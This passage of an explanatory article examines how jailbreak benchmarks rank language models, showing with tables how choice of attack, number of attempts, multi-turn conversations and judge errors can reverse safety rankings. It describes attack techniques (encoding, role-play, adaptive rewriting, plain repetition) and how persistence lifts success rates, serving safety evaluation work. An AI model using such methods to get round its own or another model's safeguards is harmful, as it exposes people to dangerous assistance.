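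For the most serious harms, the existence of a failure can also matter more than its frequency. Someone planning a bombing needs only one workable plan, so a low average success rate is little comfort if a few hours of persistence are enough to get it. GAO's four tests are too few to estimate a rate for any platform, but they covered the whole path from the first refusal to a plan that experts considered feasible, which a benchmark that scores single answers would miss.

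Individual findings can also lead to repairs. AISI reports the attacks it finds to developers, and Davies says his team worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix several of them. A model with a long list of published failures may therefore be safer than one that nobody has attacked.

That depends on the developer acting on what people find. The quickest of FAR.AI's three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Struppek and colleagues reused it unchanged, and it worked on every request. V4-Pro would have received a perfect score on a benchmark of plain harmful requests, but anyone who had seen the old post had reason to try the attack again.

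## How the choice of attack and the attacker's budget change the order

DeepSeek-V4-Pro got a perfect score under one attack and the worst possible score under another. The choice of attack can also change which of two models looks safer, as can the number of attempts an attacker gets.

### When one attack decides the ranking

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Three of the tests are jailbreak attacks that use harmful requests from the same public collection. One uses ready-made tricks such as role-play and manipulative instructions. Another encodes the request, for example in a cipher. The third is an adaptive attack, in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The results are robustness scores, which give the percentage of attacks a model withstood.

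| Model | Ready-made tricks | Encoded requests | Adaptive attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 | 90.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.1 | 71.6 | 41 | 70.5 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 41 to Grok 4 Fast's 23 on the adaptive attack and leads by about two points on ready-made tricks. Grok leads only on encoded requests, 99.7 to 71.6, but that lead is large enough to give it the higher average, 73.2 to 70.5. Without the encoding attack, Claude would lead 70.0 to 59.9.

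The average weights the three attacks equally. If the encoding attack counted for about 26% and the other two split the rest equally, the models would tie. A third and a quarter are both reasonable weights for the encoding attack, but a quarter would put Claude first.

The adaptive attack arguably deserves more weight, since a determined attacker would also learn from refusals. But an encoding attack takes little skill to copy, so more people can exploit a weakness to it. Its results are harder to interpret, though, because a model may withstand an encoded request either by recognising the harm or by failing to decode it.

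Deniz and colleagues last tested these older models in November 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how Anthropic's and xAI's current models compare. The tested models are also small, but the main tables list them as "Claude-3.5" and "Grok 4", and only an appendix gives their full names.

In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide a larger set of comparisons. They ran 15 attacks on nine closed models, using 342 harmful requests, and reported an ASR (lower is better) for each pair of attack and model.

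| Attack | GPT-5 | o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rewrites the request step by step | 14% | 52% | 61% | 1% |
| AI explores several rewrites in a branching search | 56% | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Encoded requests | 61% | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| Requests phrased in the past tense | 25% | 29% | 87% | 24% |
| Average of all 15 attacks | 28% | 21% | 38% | 11% |

The first two attacks are similar in that both use an AI model to rewrite the request, yet they put GPT-5 and o1 in opposite orders. Over all 15 attacks, o1 does better on nine and GPT-5 on six, so a benchmark containing only a few of these attacks could easily rank either one higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results vary the most of the nine models, with ASRs from 4% to 87%, so some of them would support almost any description of its safety.

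Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead depends much less on which attacks are chosen. It had or tied for the lowest ASR on 12 of the 15 attacks. Similarly, in the results from Deniz and colleagues in the table above, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best score on all three attacks. A model that is far ahead usually stays ahead when the attack changes, but the order of closely matched models is much less reliable.

Both papers use the label "Claude-3.5", but for different models. Chen and colleagues use it for Sonnet, which failed on only 5% of encoded requests, while in the other paper it refers to Haiku, which failed on 28%. A reader who saw only the labels might conclude that the papers contradict each other, or might give one model the other's reputation.

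### Counting the best of many attempts

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. A one-shot test allows one per goal, while a best-of-K test counts a goal as met if any of K attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, the chance of meeting a goal is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, the same formula that explained why famous models collect more published failures. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of meeting the goal within 392 attempts.

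The number 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues had tried two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Their own method did not change the requests but varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The rival method searched automatically for a string of characters to add to each request. Their method had an ASR of 89% and the rival one 31%, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

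The two methods got very different numbers of attempts at each goal. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and collected eight answers under each, or 392 per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer for the judge. The rival method's search produced 500 versions of the added string, but the target model gave only one answer, to the last version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of those versions and counted the best result. The published figures don't show which method would have won that test.

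Chouldechova and colleagues then used two Llama 2 models to check how much the settings themselves mattered. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed at about 20% under almost all of them, but the best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings became more random. More randomness reduced the chance of success on many requests, but it raised the chance on others from practically zero to slightly more than zero, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

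This finding matters for comparing models because models can fail in different patterns. Suppose model A always complies with 20 of 100 harmful goals and never with the other 80, while model B has a 5% chance of complying on any attempt at any goal.

| | 1 attempt per goal | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 5% | 23% | 92% |

B looks four times as safe as A in a one-shot test, but A looks safer from the fifth attempt onward. Both results are correct. B is the better choice if most people give up after one refusal, while A is better at stopping someone willing to ask 50 times, at least for the 80 goals it always refuses.

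The order can reverse because A's chance of failure varies from goal to goal. If each model's chance of failure were the same for every goal, the model with the lower chance would come out ahead at any number of attempts. Readers can't tell from a single published ASR whether a model's chance of failure varies this way, so they can't convert a one-shot result into a best-of-50 result, or the reverse, without the results for each goal and attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies don't clearly state how they calculated their ASRs.

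### How the budget changes the gap

Even when the order stays the same, the number of attempts can change how far apart two models seem. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra with 0.3% of their messages and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL with 11.4%. The formula gives these chances of at least one break:

| Attempts | 0.3% per attempt | 11.4% per attempt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
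| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% | 38 |
| 10 | 3% | 70% | 24 |
| 100 | 26% | nearly 100% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 95% | nearly 100% | 1 |

Someone praising Terra could cite the two rates to say that it is 38 times as hard to break, and a critic could cite the same rates to say that both models almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts.

The figures in the table are only illustrations, because they assume attempts are independent and equally likely to work. Real attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chances over time, while copied attacks add less than the formula predicts. If some goals are much harder than others, the formula also overstates how much persistence helps with the average goal, as it would for model A.

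The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker it is meant to represent. A curious teenager may try three times, while a criminal group with a script may try thousands. A company can limit one person's attempts by suspending accounts after repeated harmful requests, although an attacker can open more accounts. Nobody can suspend the users of a model they have downloaded, so a large budget is more realistic for open-weight models than for closed ones. A leaderboard that allows the same number of attempts, K, for both kinds may not represent the attackers each kind faces.

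### How far plain repetition gets

Part of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from the extra attempts rather than the jailbreak itself. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but tried each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests had a success rate of 31%, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak.

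Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each plain request 50 times, with sampling set to be very random, and got an attack success rate (ASR) of 83%. That is close to the ASR of the best jailbreak and well above that of most other jailbreaks, which scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the two research groups used different judges.

The 83% probably overstates the danger. Several of the requests that Chu and colleagues treat as harmful are harmless, so some of the successes may be answers a model should give. Ordinary users also rarely choose such a random setting, which can produce nonsense.

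Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, avoided some of these problems. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 requests on subjects such as bombs, fraud and poisoning, repeating each one 100 times without any jailbreak. They used the default randomness of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. The model complied with none of the requests when asked once, but over 100 attempts an AI judge that looked for specific and convincing answers counted at least one success on half of them. A team member who read the answers informally put the figure at about 42%, while a simpler judge put it far higher.

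The two results are compatible. If every attempt at every goal had the same chance of success, a 50% success rate after 100 attempts would mean a chance of only about 0.7% per attempt. Trying all 50 requests once would then produce no successes about 71% of the time. A developer could therefore accurately report that its model refused every request, even though repeating each one 100 times would get answers to about half of them.

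Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, and Nguyen and colleagues ran it without outside filters. Newer models may be much more consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with only one of FAR.AI's plain technical requests, even with ten attempts at each. Ten attempts are a stricter test than one, but they would usually miss a failure that occurs 0.7% of the time.

### When a new budget reverses the result

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how budgets affect the ranking of attacks. On Vicuna 7B, another small open-weight model, they compared an attack that hides the request in a fictional story with one that repeatedly rewrites the request. Under the original rules, the story attack got one answer per goal, while the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 through five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The researchers then let both attacks collect up to five answers each.

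| Attack | Original rules | ASR | New rules | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 1 answer | 32% | 5 answers | 66% |
| Rewriting | 5 searches, up to 25 answers | 64% | 1 search, up to 5 answers | 16% |

The rewriting attack went from 32 points ahead to 50 points behind. The smaller number of answers may not explain all of the decline, because the new rules also left the attack with a single starting point. If the first rewrite goes in a bad direction, the later ones may never recover. Even with the same limit on answers, the attacks don't use equal amounts of computation, because the rewriting attack also uses the model to revise and assess its own prompts.

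Nguyen and colleagues report reversals between attacks but none between models. Their main experiment used eight attacks on three models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. According to the stricter AI judge, Vicuna was the weakest on seven of the eight attacks, and Llama 2 did better than Qwen3 on seven of the eight. A single attack can still give a misleading order. The story attack, for example, worked on 32% of goals against Vicuna and 50% against Qwen3.

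Rankings of attacks can still affect rankings of models indirectly. Benchmark developers tend to include attacks with a record of success, and that record depends on the budgets earlier researchers allowed. If the story attack had looked weak in a one-answer test and a benchmark's developers had left it out, they would have missed the attack on which Qwen3 did worst.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, instead of reporting it for one budget, so that readers can find the point that matches the attacker they worry about. They also suggest giving plain requests the same number of attempts as the jailbreak, which would show how much of the success comes from repetition.

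### One message or a whole conversation

An attacker who meets a refusal can also change tactics within the same conversation, by rephrasing the request, breaking it into harmless-looking parts or escalating gradually. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with both kinds of attack. Each model received 2,006 single messages and faced an average of 466 attacks that could develop over several turns. These are some of the ASRs:

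| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Some models rank very differently under single-message attacks than under attacks over several turns. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are practically tied on single messages, but over several turns they are 80 points apart, with Nova the best of all 15 models and Grok the worst. GPT-5.4 does far better than Nova on single messages but far worse over several turns.

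The two tests must have differed in more than the attacker's persistence, which Conley and Chang present as the cause of the difference between the columns. If a conversation simply gave the attacker more chances with the same requests, the success rate couldn't fall, but it fell by between 26 and 35 points for all three Amazon models.

The two tests probably used different requests, among other differences. In the single-message test, the most successful attacks sought hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. In the conversations, the categories with the highest success rates included murder and the exploitation of people and forests. A model that refuses requests about murder more reliably than requests for profanity could do better in the conversations for that reason alone. Each column is useful for comparing models, but the difference between them combines the effect of persistence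 with the effect of a change of subject.

Cisco's team also built its collections partly from prompts with a high success rate, but didn't report which models those prompts had worked on. If they had worked mainly on some of the 15 models, those models would look weaker than they are. OpenAI's old conversations were similarly a harder test for OpenAI's models than for Claude.

The attack strategy mattered less than the choice of model. Conley and Chang grouped the attacks into five strategies, and the average success rate ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, though, the strongest and weakest models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. Grok without reasoning did badly on all five, so its poor result doesn't depend on any one strategy.

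Turning on reasoning cut Grok's ASR in conversations from 88% to 43%, but Grok moved only from last to third from last because most of the other models had much lower ASRs. The five Claude models also held their position fairly well. None of them exceeded 4% on single messages or about 16% in conversations.

### When the order survives a change of attack

The best evidence that a ranking can hold up under stronger attacks comes from FAR.AI. Timm and colleagues report how many universal jailbreaks came from random search and how many from attacks an expert built by hand.

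| Model | Random search (1,000 attacks) | Expert-guided (500 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert help made the attacks about 12 times as likely to succeed against Grok and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. The order did not change, but the relative gap narrowed. Random search found three and a half times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini, while the expert found fewer than twice as many. As with the number of attempts, the order is safer to quote than the ratio.

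The models' weak points were also similar under random search and expert guidance. For each method, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and domain (five in all) by average attack success rate. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The expert mostly made attacks more effective where the models were already weak, and did not discover new weaknesses.

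Differences in reasoning level are also unlikely to explain the order. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, and Grok and Gemini ran at their highest level throughout. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium level in the first round, which should have made them easier to break, but no attack on them reached the later rounds, which used a higher level.

FAR.AI's ranking may be steadier than the one from Deniz and colleagues partly because it draws on so many techniques. Some techniques worked well on both Grok and Gemini and in every domain, while others helped with one model or domain but not another. One such uneven technique can change the order in a ranking based on three attacks, but across hundreds of combinations many of these differences should cancel out.

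However, the correlation of 0.93 between the two searches is less impressive than it seems, because the expert worked from the same 67 techniques as the random search and mainly left out the ones that rarely helped. Each of the 23 core strategies also made up about the same share of both sets of combinations. The result therefore shows that the order holds when someone combines the same techniques more skilfully, but not that it would hold with different techniques or with a different expert, since one person chose all 500 combinations.

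Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because running them on every goal would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied at zero, because an adaptive attack might break one much sooner than the other.

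Models that score almost the same on fixed attacks can score very differently on adaptive ones. Deniz and colleagues found less than one point between four older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on fixed attacks. On the adaptive attack, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 41, respectively. Chen and colleagues saw a smaller change with their own multi-turn adaptive attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the hardest model to break, although its attack success rate was 40%, compared with an average of 11% across all the attacks. But o1 fell from second on that average to fifth.

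## How the choice of judge changes the order

Testers who agree on the attacks and the number of attempts can still rank models differently if they use different judges to decide which answers count as successes. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96% under one judge, the highest of eight attacks, and 2.7% under another, the lowest.

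### What each kind of judge gets wrong

The 96% came from word matching, the simplest kind of judge. A program searches each answer for phrases that models use when they refuse, and it counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) prints a typical list, which includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "As an" and "Hello". With this list, the program would count an answer as a refusal if it opened with "Hello" and then gave complete instructions for a crime. Word matching can also count useless answers as successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which doesn't help an attacker.

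A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. It can miss harms outside the categories it learned and flag harmless answers because they contain alarming words. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on identical answers. One was OpenAI's Moderation tool, which has no category for misinformation and missed many answers to requests for it. The tool also receives only the answer, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

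A general language model can instead score answers by a rubric, a set of written instructions. It can often tell a translation from an answer, but the tone of the answer may sway it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to an answer, such as its style, could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports that apologetic wording alone can shift judges' preferences about which source is safer by up to 98%.

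Judges don't always follow the rubric, either. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A tester who wants to apply one developer's policy on hacking may therefore get verdicts that reflect the judge's definition of safety instead.

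Human labels are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but people can only judge what they understand. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program may know whether code would work, yet accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. People also have to decide what counts. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if the steps would fail, but fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm.

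Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automatic judges with human labels on the same 596 answers. The error rates in the paper are enough to work out the success rate that each judge would have reported:

| Judge | Real successes it counted | Failed attacks it counted as successes | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
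| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 6% | 1% | 3% |

A developer could quote 3% and a critic 53% for the same answers. The comparison puts the language-model judges at a disadvantage, since all three were small and Gao did not tune their instructions. It also favours the classifier, because the answers came from the set that HarmBench's creators used to validate it. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the judge closest to the human labels was GPT-4o, a larger language model given explicit criteria for harm.

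### How judge errors create a gap between equal models

If a judge made the same errors on every model, the scores would be wrong but the order would usually be right. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when the errors differ. They describe a judge by two rates:

- the true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes;
- the false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes.

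With one attempt per goal, real successes make up a share α of the answers, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − α, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. On average, therefore,

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. The rates below follow from their figures.

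| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model B looks 14 points worse than Model A, although the two are equally safe. Publishing the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the judge is equally accurate on both models. Its errors on A's answers are mostly missed successes, while its errors on B's are mostly false alarms.

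Anyone who knows the two rates for each model can undo the distortion by solving the equation for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. The correction is only as accurate as the rates, which testers have to estimate by having people label a sample of each model's answers. It also becomes unstable when a judge is poor. If TPR and FPR are only 0.1 apart, an error of one point in the ASR becomes an error of ten points in α.

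False positives matter most for the safest models, because nearly all attacks on them fail. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against two models, and the judge detects 90% of the successes on both. If its false positive rate is 1% on one model and 3% on the other, their expected ASRs are 1.9% and 3.9%. The judge's errors alone would make one model appear about twice as easy to jailbreak.

Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. A judge with a 2% false positive rate has an 87% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 independent attempts, even if the model never complies. A best-of-100 score therefore needs a far more reliable judge than a single-attempt score.

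Testers have found that a judge's error rate can differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that both of their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as compliance, which rarely happened with other models. HarmBench found that attack success rates fell when models wrote longer answers. Adding words to the end of a harmful answer is unlikely to make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge made different errors on long answers.

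### When models change places

Andriushchenko and colleagues also scored a jailbreak on two Claude models with two judges. Chouldechova and colleagues report the results:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks 16 points safer than Sonnet under the fixed rules but 28 points less safe when ChatGPT is the judge. Sonnet's score hardly changes, so the two judges must disagree mainly about Haiku's answers. Without human labels for those answers, nobody can tell from these figures which order is right.

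Wan and colleagues did have human labels when they found a similar reversal. They attacked Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with 520 harmful requests each, using an automatic search for characters to add to the request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers. Six of the eight judges put the models within a point of each other, but the other two disagreed about which was safer. The published counts allow a breakdown of their verdicts:

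| Judge | Llama 2: real successes | Llama 2: false alarms | Llama 2: ASR | Llama 3: real successes | Llama 3: false alarms | Llama 3: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 22 | – | 4.2% | 26 | – | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 17 | 6 | 4.4% | 10 | 0 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7 | 11 | 3.5% | 6 | 34 | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer by missing 16 of the 26 attacks that really succeeded against it. In 14 of those, Llama 3 had answered a request for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Some of these misses reflect a difference of opinion about what counts as harm, and another annotator might have given the same label as the classifier. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look less safe by raising 34 false alarms. Word matching identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

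When researchers make many comparisons, some gaps will look significant by chance, so Wan and colleagues applied a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. After the correction, the gap measured by OpenAI Moderation was still significant, but the one measured by the HarmBench classifier was not. The small gap in the human labels was well within what chance would produce.

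The gap that passed the statistical test came mostly from misread refusals. A significance test can show that a judge would probably flag more of one model's answers again, whether or not those flags are correct.

Testers can't simply look up a judge's error rates, because the rates can change from one comparison to another. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of real successes in Gao's comparison but only 27 of 48 (56%) in this one, so using Gao's rates to correct Wan and colleagues' scores would give the wrong answer.

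Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change the order. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to HarmBench's 400 requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm. These are the shares of answers that Sonnet marked as harmful under three of them:

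| Instructions | MiniMax M2 | GPT-4.1 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Wording 2 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 8.9% | 8.3% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Wording 3 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 29.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fourth safest under the first wording, third under the second and fifth under the third. DeepSeek V3 came last under all 12 wordings, although its rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. MiniMax M2 had or tied for the lowest rate every time, but its lead over GPT-4.1 was sometimes too small to be reliable.

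Most of the variation came from copyright, where the share marked as harmful moved by 39.6 points depending on the wording. People disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. For chemical and biological requests the range was only 4.3 points, though that is still large compared with the average rate of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was most accurate. Sonnet also judged its own answers alongside other models', and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output.

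A change of judge does not always change the order, even when it changes the scores enormously. Averaging Nguyen and colleagues' results over their eight attacks gives these ASRs:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model with a rubric | 10% | 23% | 47% |

Llama 2 is the safest and Vicuna the least safe under all three judges. But a reader who compared Vicuna's 28% from the classifier with Qwen3's 74% from word matching would wrongly conclude that Vicuna is safer than Qwen3. Scores from different studies often come from different judges, too.

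### How judges do on the hard cases

In March 2026 Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published an audit of judges on the kind of answers that jailbreaks produce. It had four steps:

1. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both in plain words and with four kinds of attack.
2. An automatic judge scored the answers, and they kept only those it flagged as harmful.
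3. People rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, but its two batches add up to 6,642.)
4. They compared four other judges with the human ratings on a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

On average, the four judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

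A stricter or looser cut-off would not have helped much. On Llama's answers, one of the judges scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for random scores.

Judges performed only slightly better than a coin flip on the answers Schwinn and colleagues selected, but the researchers' broader conclusion about safety tests of this kind does not hold for all the answers in a typical test. They kept only flagged answers, which removed the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Wan and colleagues kept every answer in their comparison, and all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040.

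The difficult answers can still decide the result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are obvious refusals and 100 are hard to classify. A judge that gets every refusal right and guesses on the rest is 95% accurate, but its guesses determine the whole attack success rate. Wan and colleagues' eight judges disagreed on only 112 answers, but those included 39 of the 48 real successes.

Of the 6,642 flagged answers in Schwinn and colleagues' study, human raters considered only 1,437 (about 22%) harmful. Some attacks contributed far more answers than others, so the remaining 78% isn't a typical false-alarm rate. One attack makes random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 times, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless answer. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved this attack from most successful to least successful.

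Their correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but does not add back the successful attacks the judge missed. It works well for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's data, where it lowers the estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. Applied to Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers an estimate of 8% that was already far too low.

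Using several judges only partly solves the problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of models agreed better with people than single judges did, but apologetic wording still affected the panels. In the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. Shared errors like these can also make two benchmarks agree.

### Whether judge errors could reorder FAR.AI's ranking

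Many researchers leave these choices to whatever judge they use. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and another 18 left the definition to the judging model. Timm and colleagues were more careful with FAR.AI's leaderboard. An answer has to contain half of the listed harmful details and score at least 0.75 out of 1 for both compliance and relevance, so an answer that only translates the request should fail.

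Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. They chose 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with equal numbers that the judge had marked as successes and failures. The other 200 came at random from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which attacks rarely broke. This check produced the judge's overall error rates, 2.3% for false alarms and 23.6% for missed successes. Timm and colleagues also report the errors for each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend:

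| Model | Failed attacks in the sample | Counted as successes | Real successes in the sample | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 67 | 3.0% | 161 | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 4.6% | 85 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 2.0% | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0% | 0 | – |

These rates slightly understate the judge's errors. When the judge disagreed with a human label, the team labelled the answer again without knowing either verdict, and 18 of the 84 human labels changed. The team did not recheck answers on which the human and the judge had agreed, so the review could only lower the judge's error rates. Before the review, they were 2.9% and 28.5%.

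Timm and colleagues argue that the errors do not affect comparisons between models. The formula supports this claim for average success rates on Grok and Gemini. If attacks truly succeeded half the time against both, the judge would give each an ASR of about 40%. At the measured error rates, if the two models were equally safe, their judged ASRs would never differ by more than two points. But the samples are small, so the true miss rate for Gemini could be anywhere from 17% to 35%. Timm and colleagues also checked the judge on Grok 4.3, not on the newer Grok 4.5 that appears in the headline results.

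The leaderboard, however, counts universal jailbreaks, and its 75% cut-off magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack that works on every request will score only about 76% on average. If the misses are independent, such an attack would reach the required 54 of 72 goals about 71% of the time on Grok and 59% on Gemini. The judge would therefore make Gemini look somewhat safer relative to Grok than it is. That effect is much too small to explain why random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, but it could account for more of the proportionally narrower gap between 385 and 231 in the hand-built attacks.

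The 200 answers contained no successes on Claude or GPT, so nobody has measured how many the judge would miss on those models. To have missed universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge would have to miss far more successes on these models than on the others. At the overall miss rate, an attack that always worked would pass the first screen, which requires success on four of eight goals, about 98% of the time. No attack on either model passed that screen, so their lead over Grok and Gemini is unlikely to be due to successes the judge missed.

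The results for biology are less reliable because the judge missed 20 of 60 real successes there, or 33%. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average and would reach the 75% cut-off less than a tenth of the time. The miss rate must be lower for some attacks, since the judge found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But some attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini that scored below the cut-off in biology may have been universal jailbreaks that the judge missed.

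## Whether safety benchmarks agree with one another

A biased judge, an unusual choice of attacks or a generous number of attempts can distort a benchmark's ranking. Researchers can look for such distortions by running several benchmarks on the same models and comparing the results. If two benchmarks measure the same property well, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. Several groups of researchers checked this in 2026 and found that the safety rankings were often only weakly related.

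### How to measure agreement

Different tests score models in different units, so researchers usually compare ranks. The most common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

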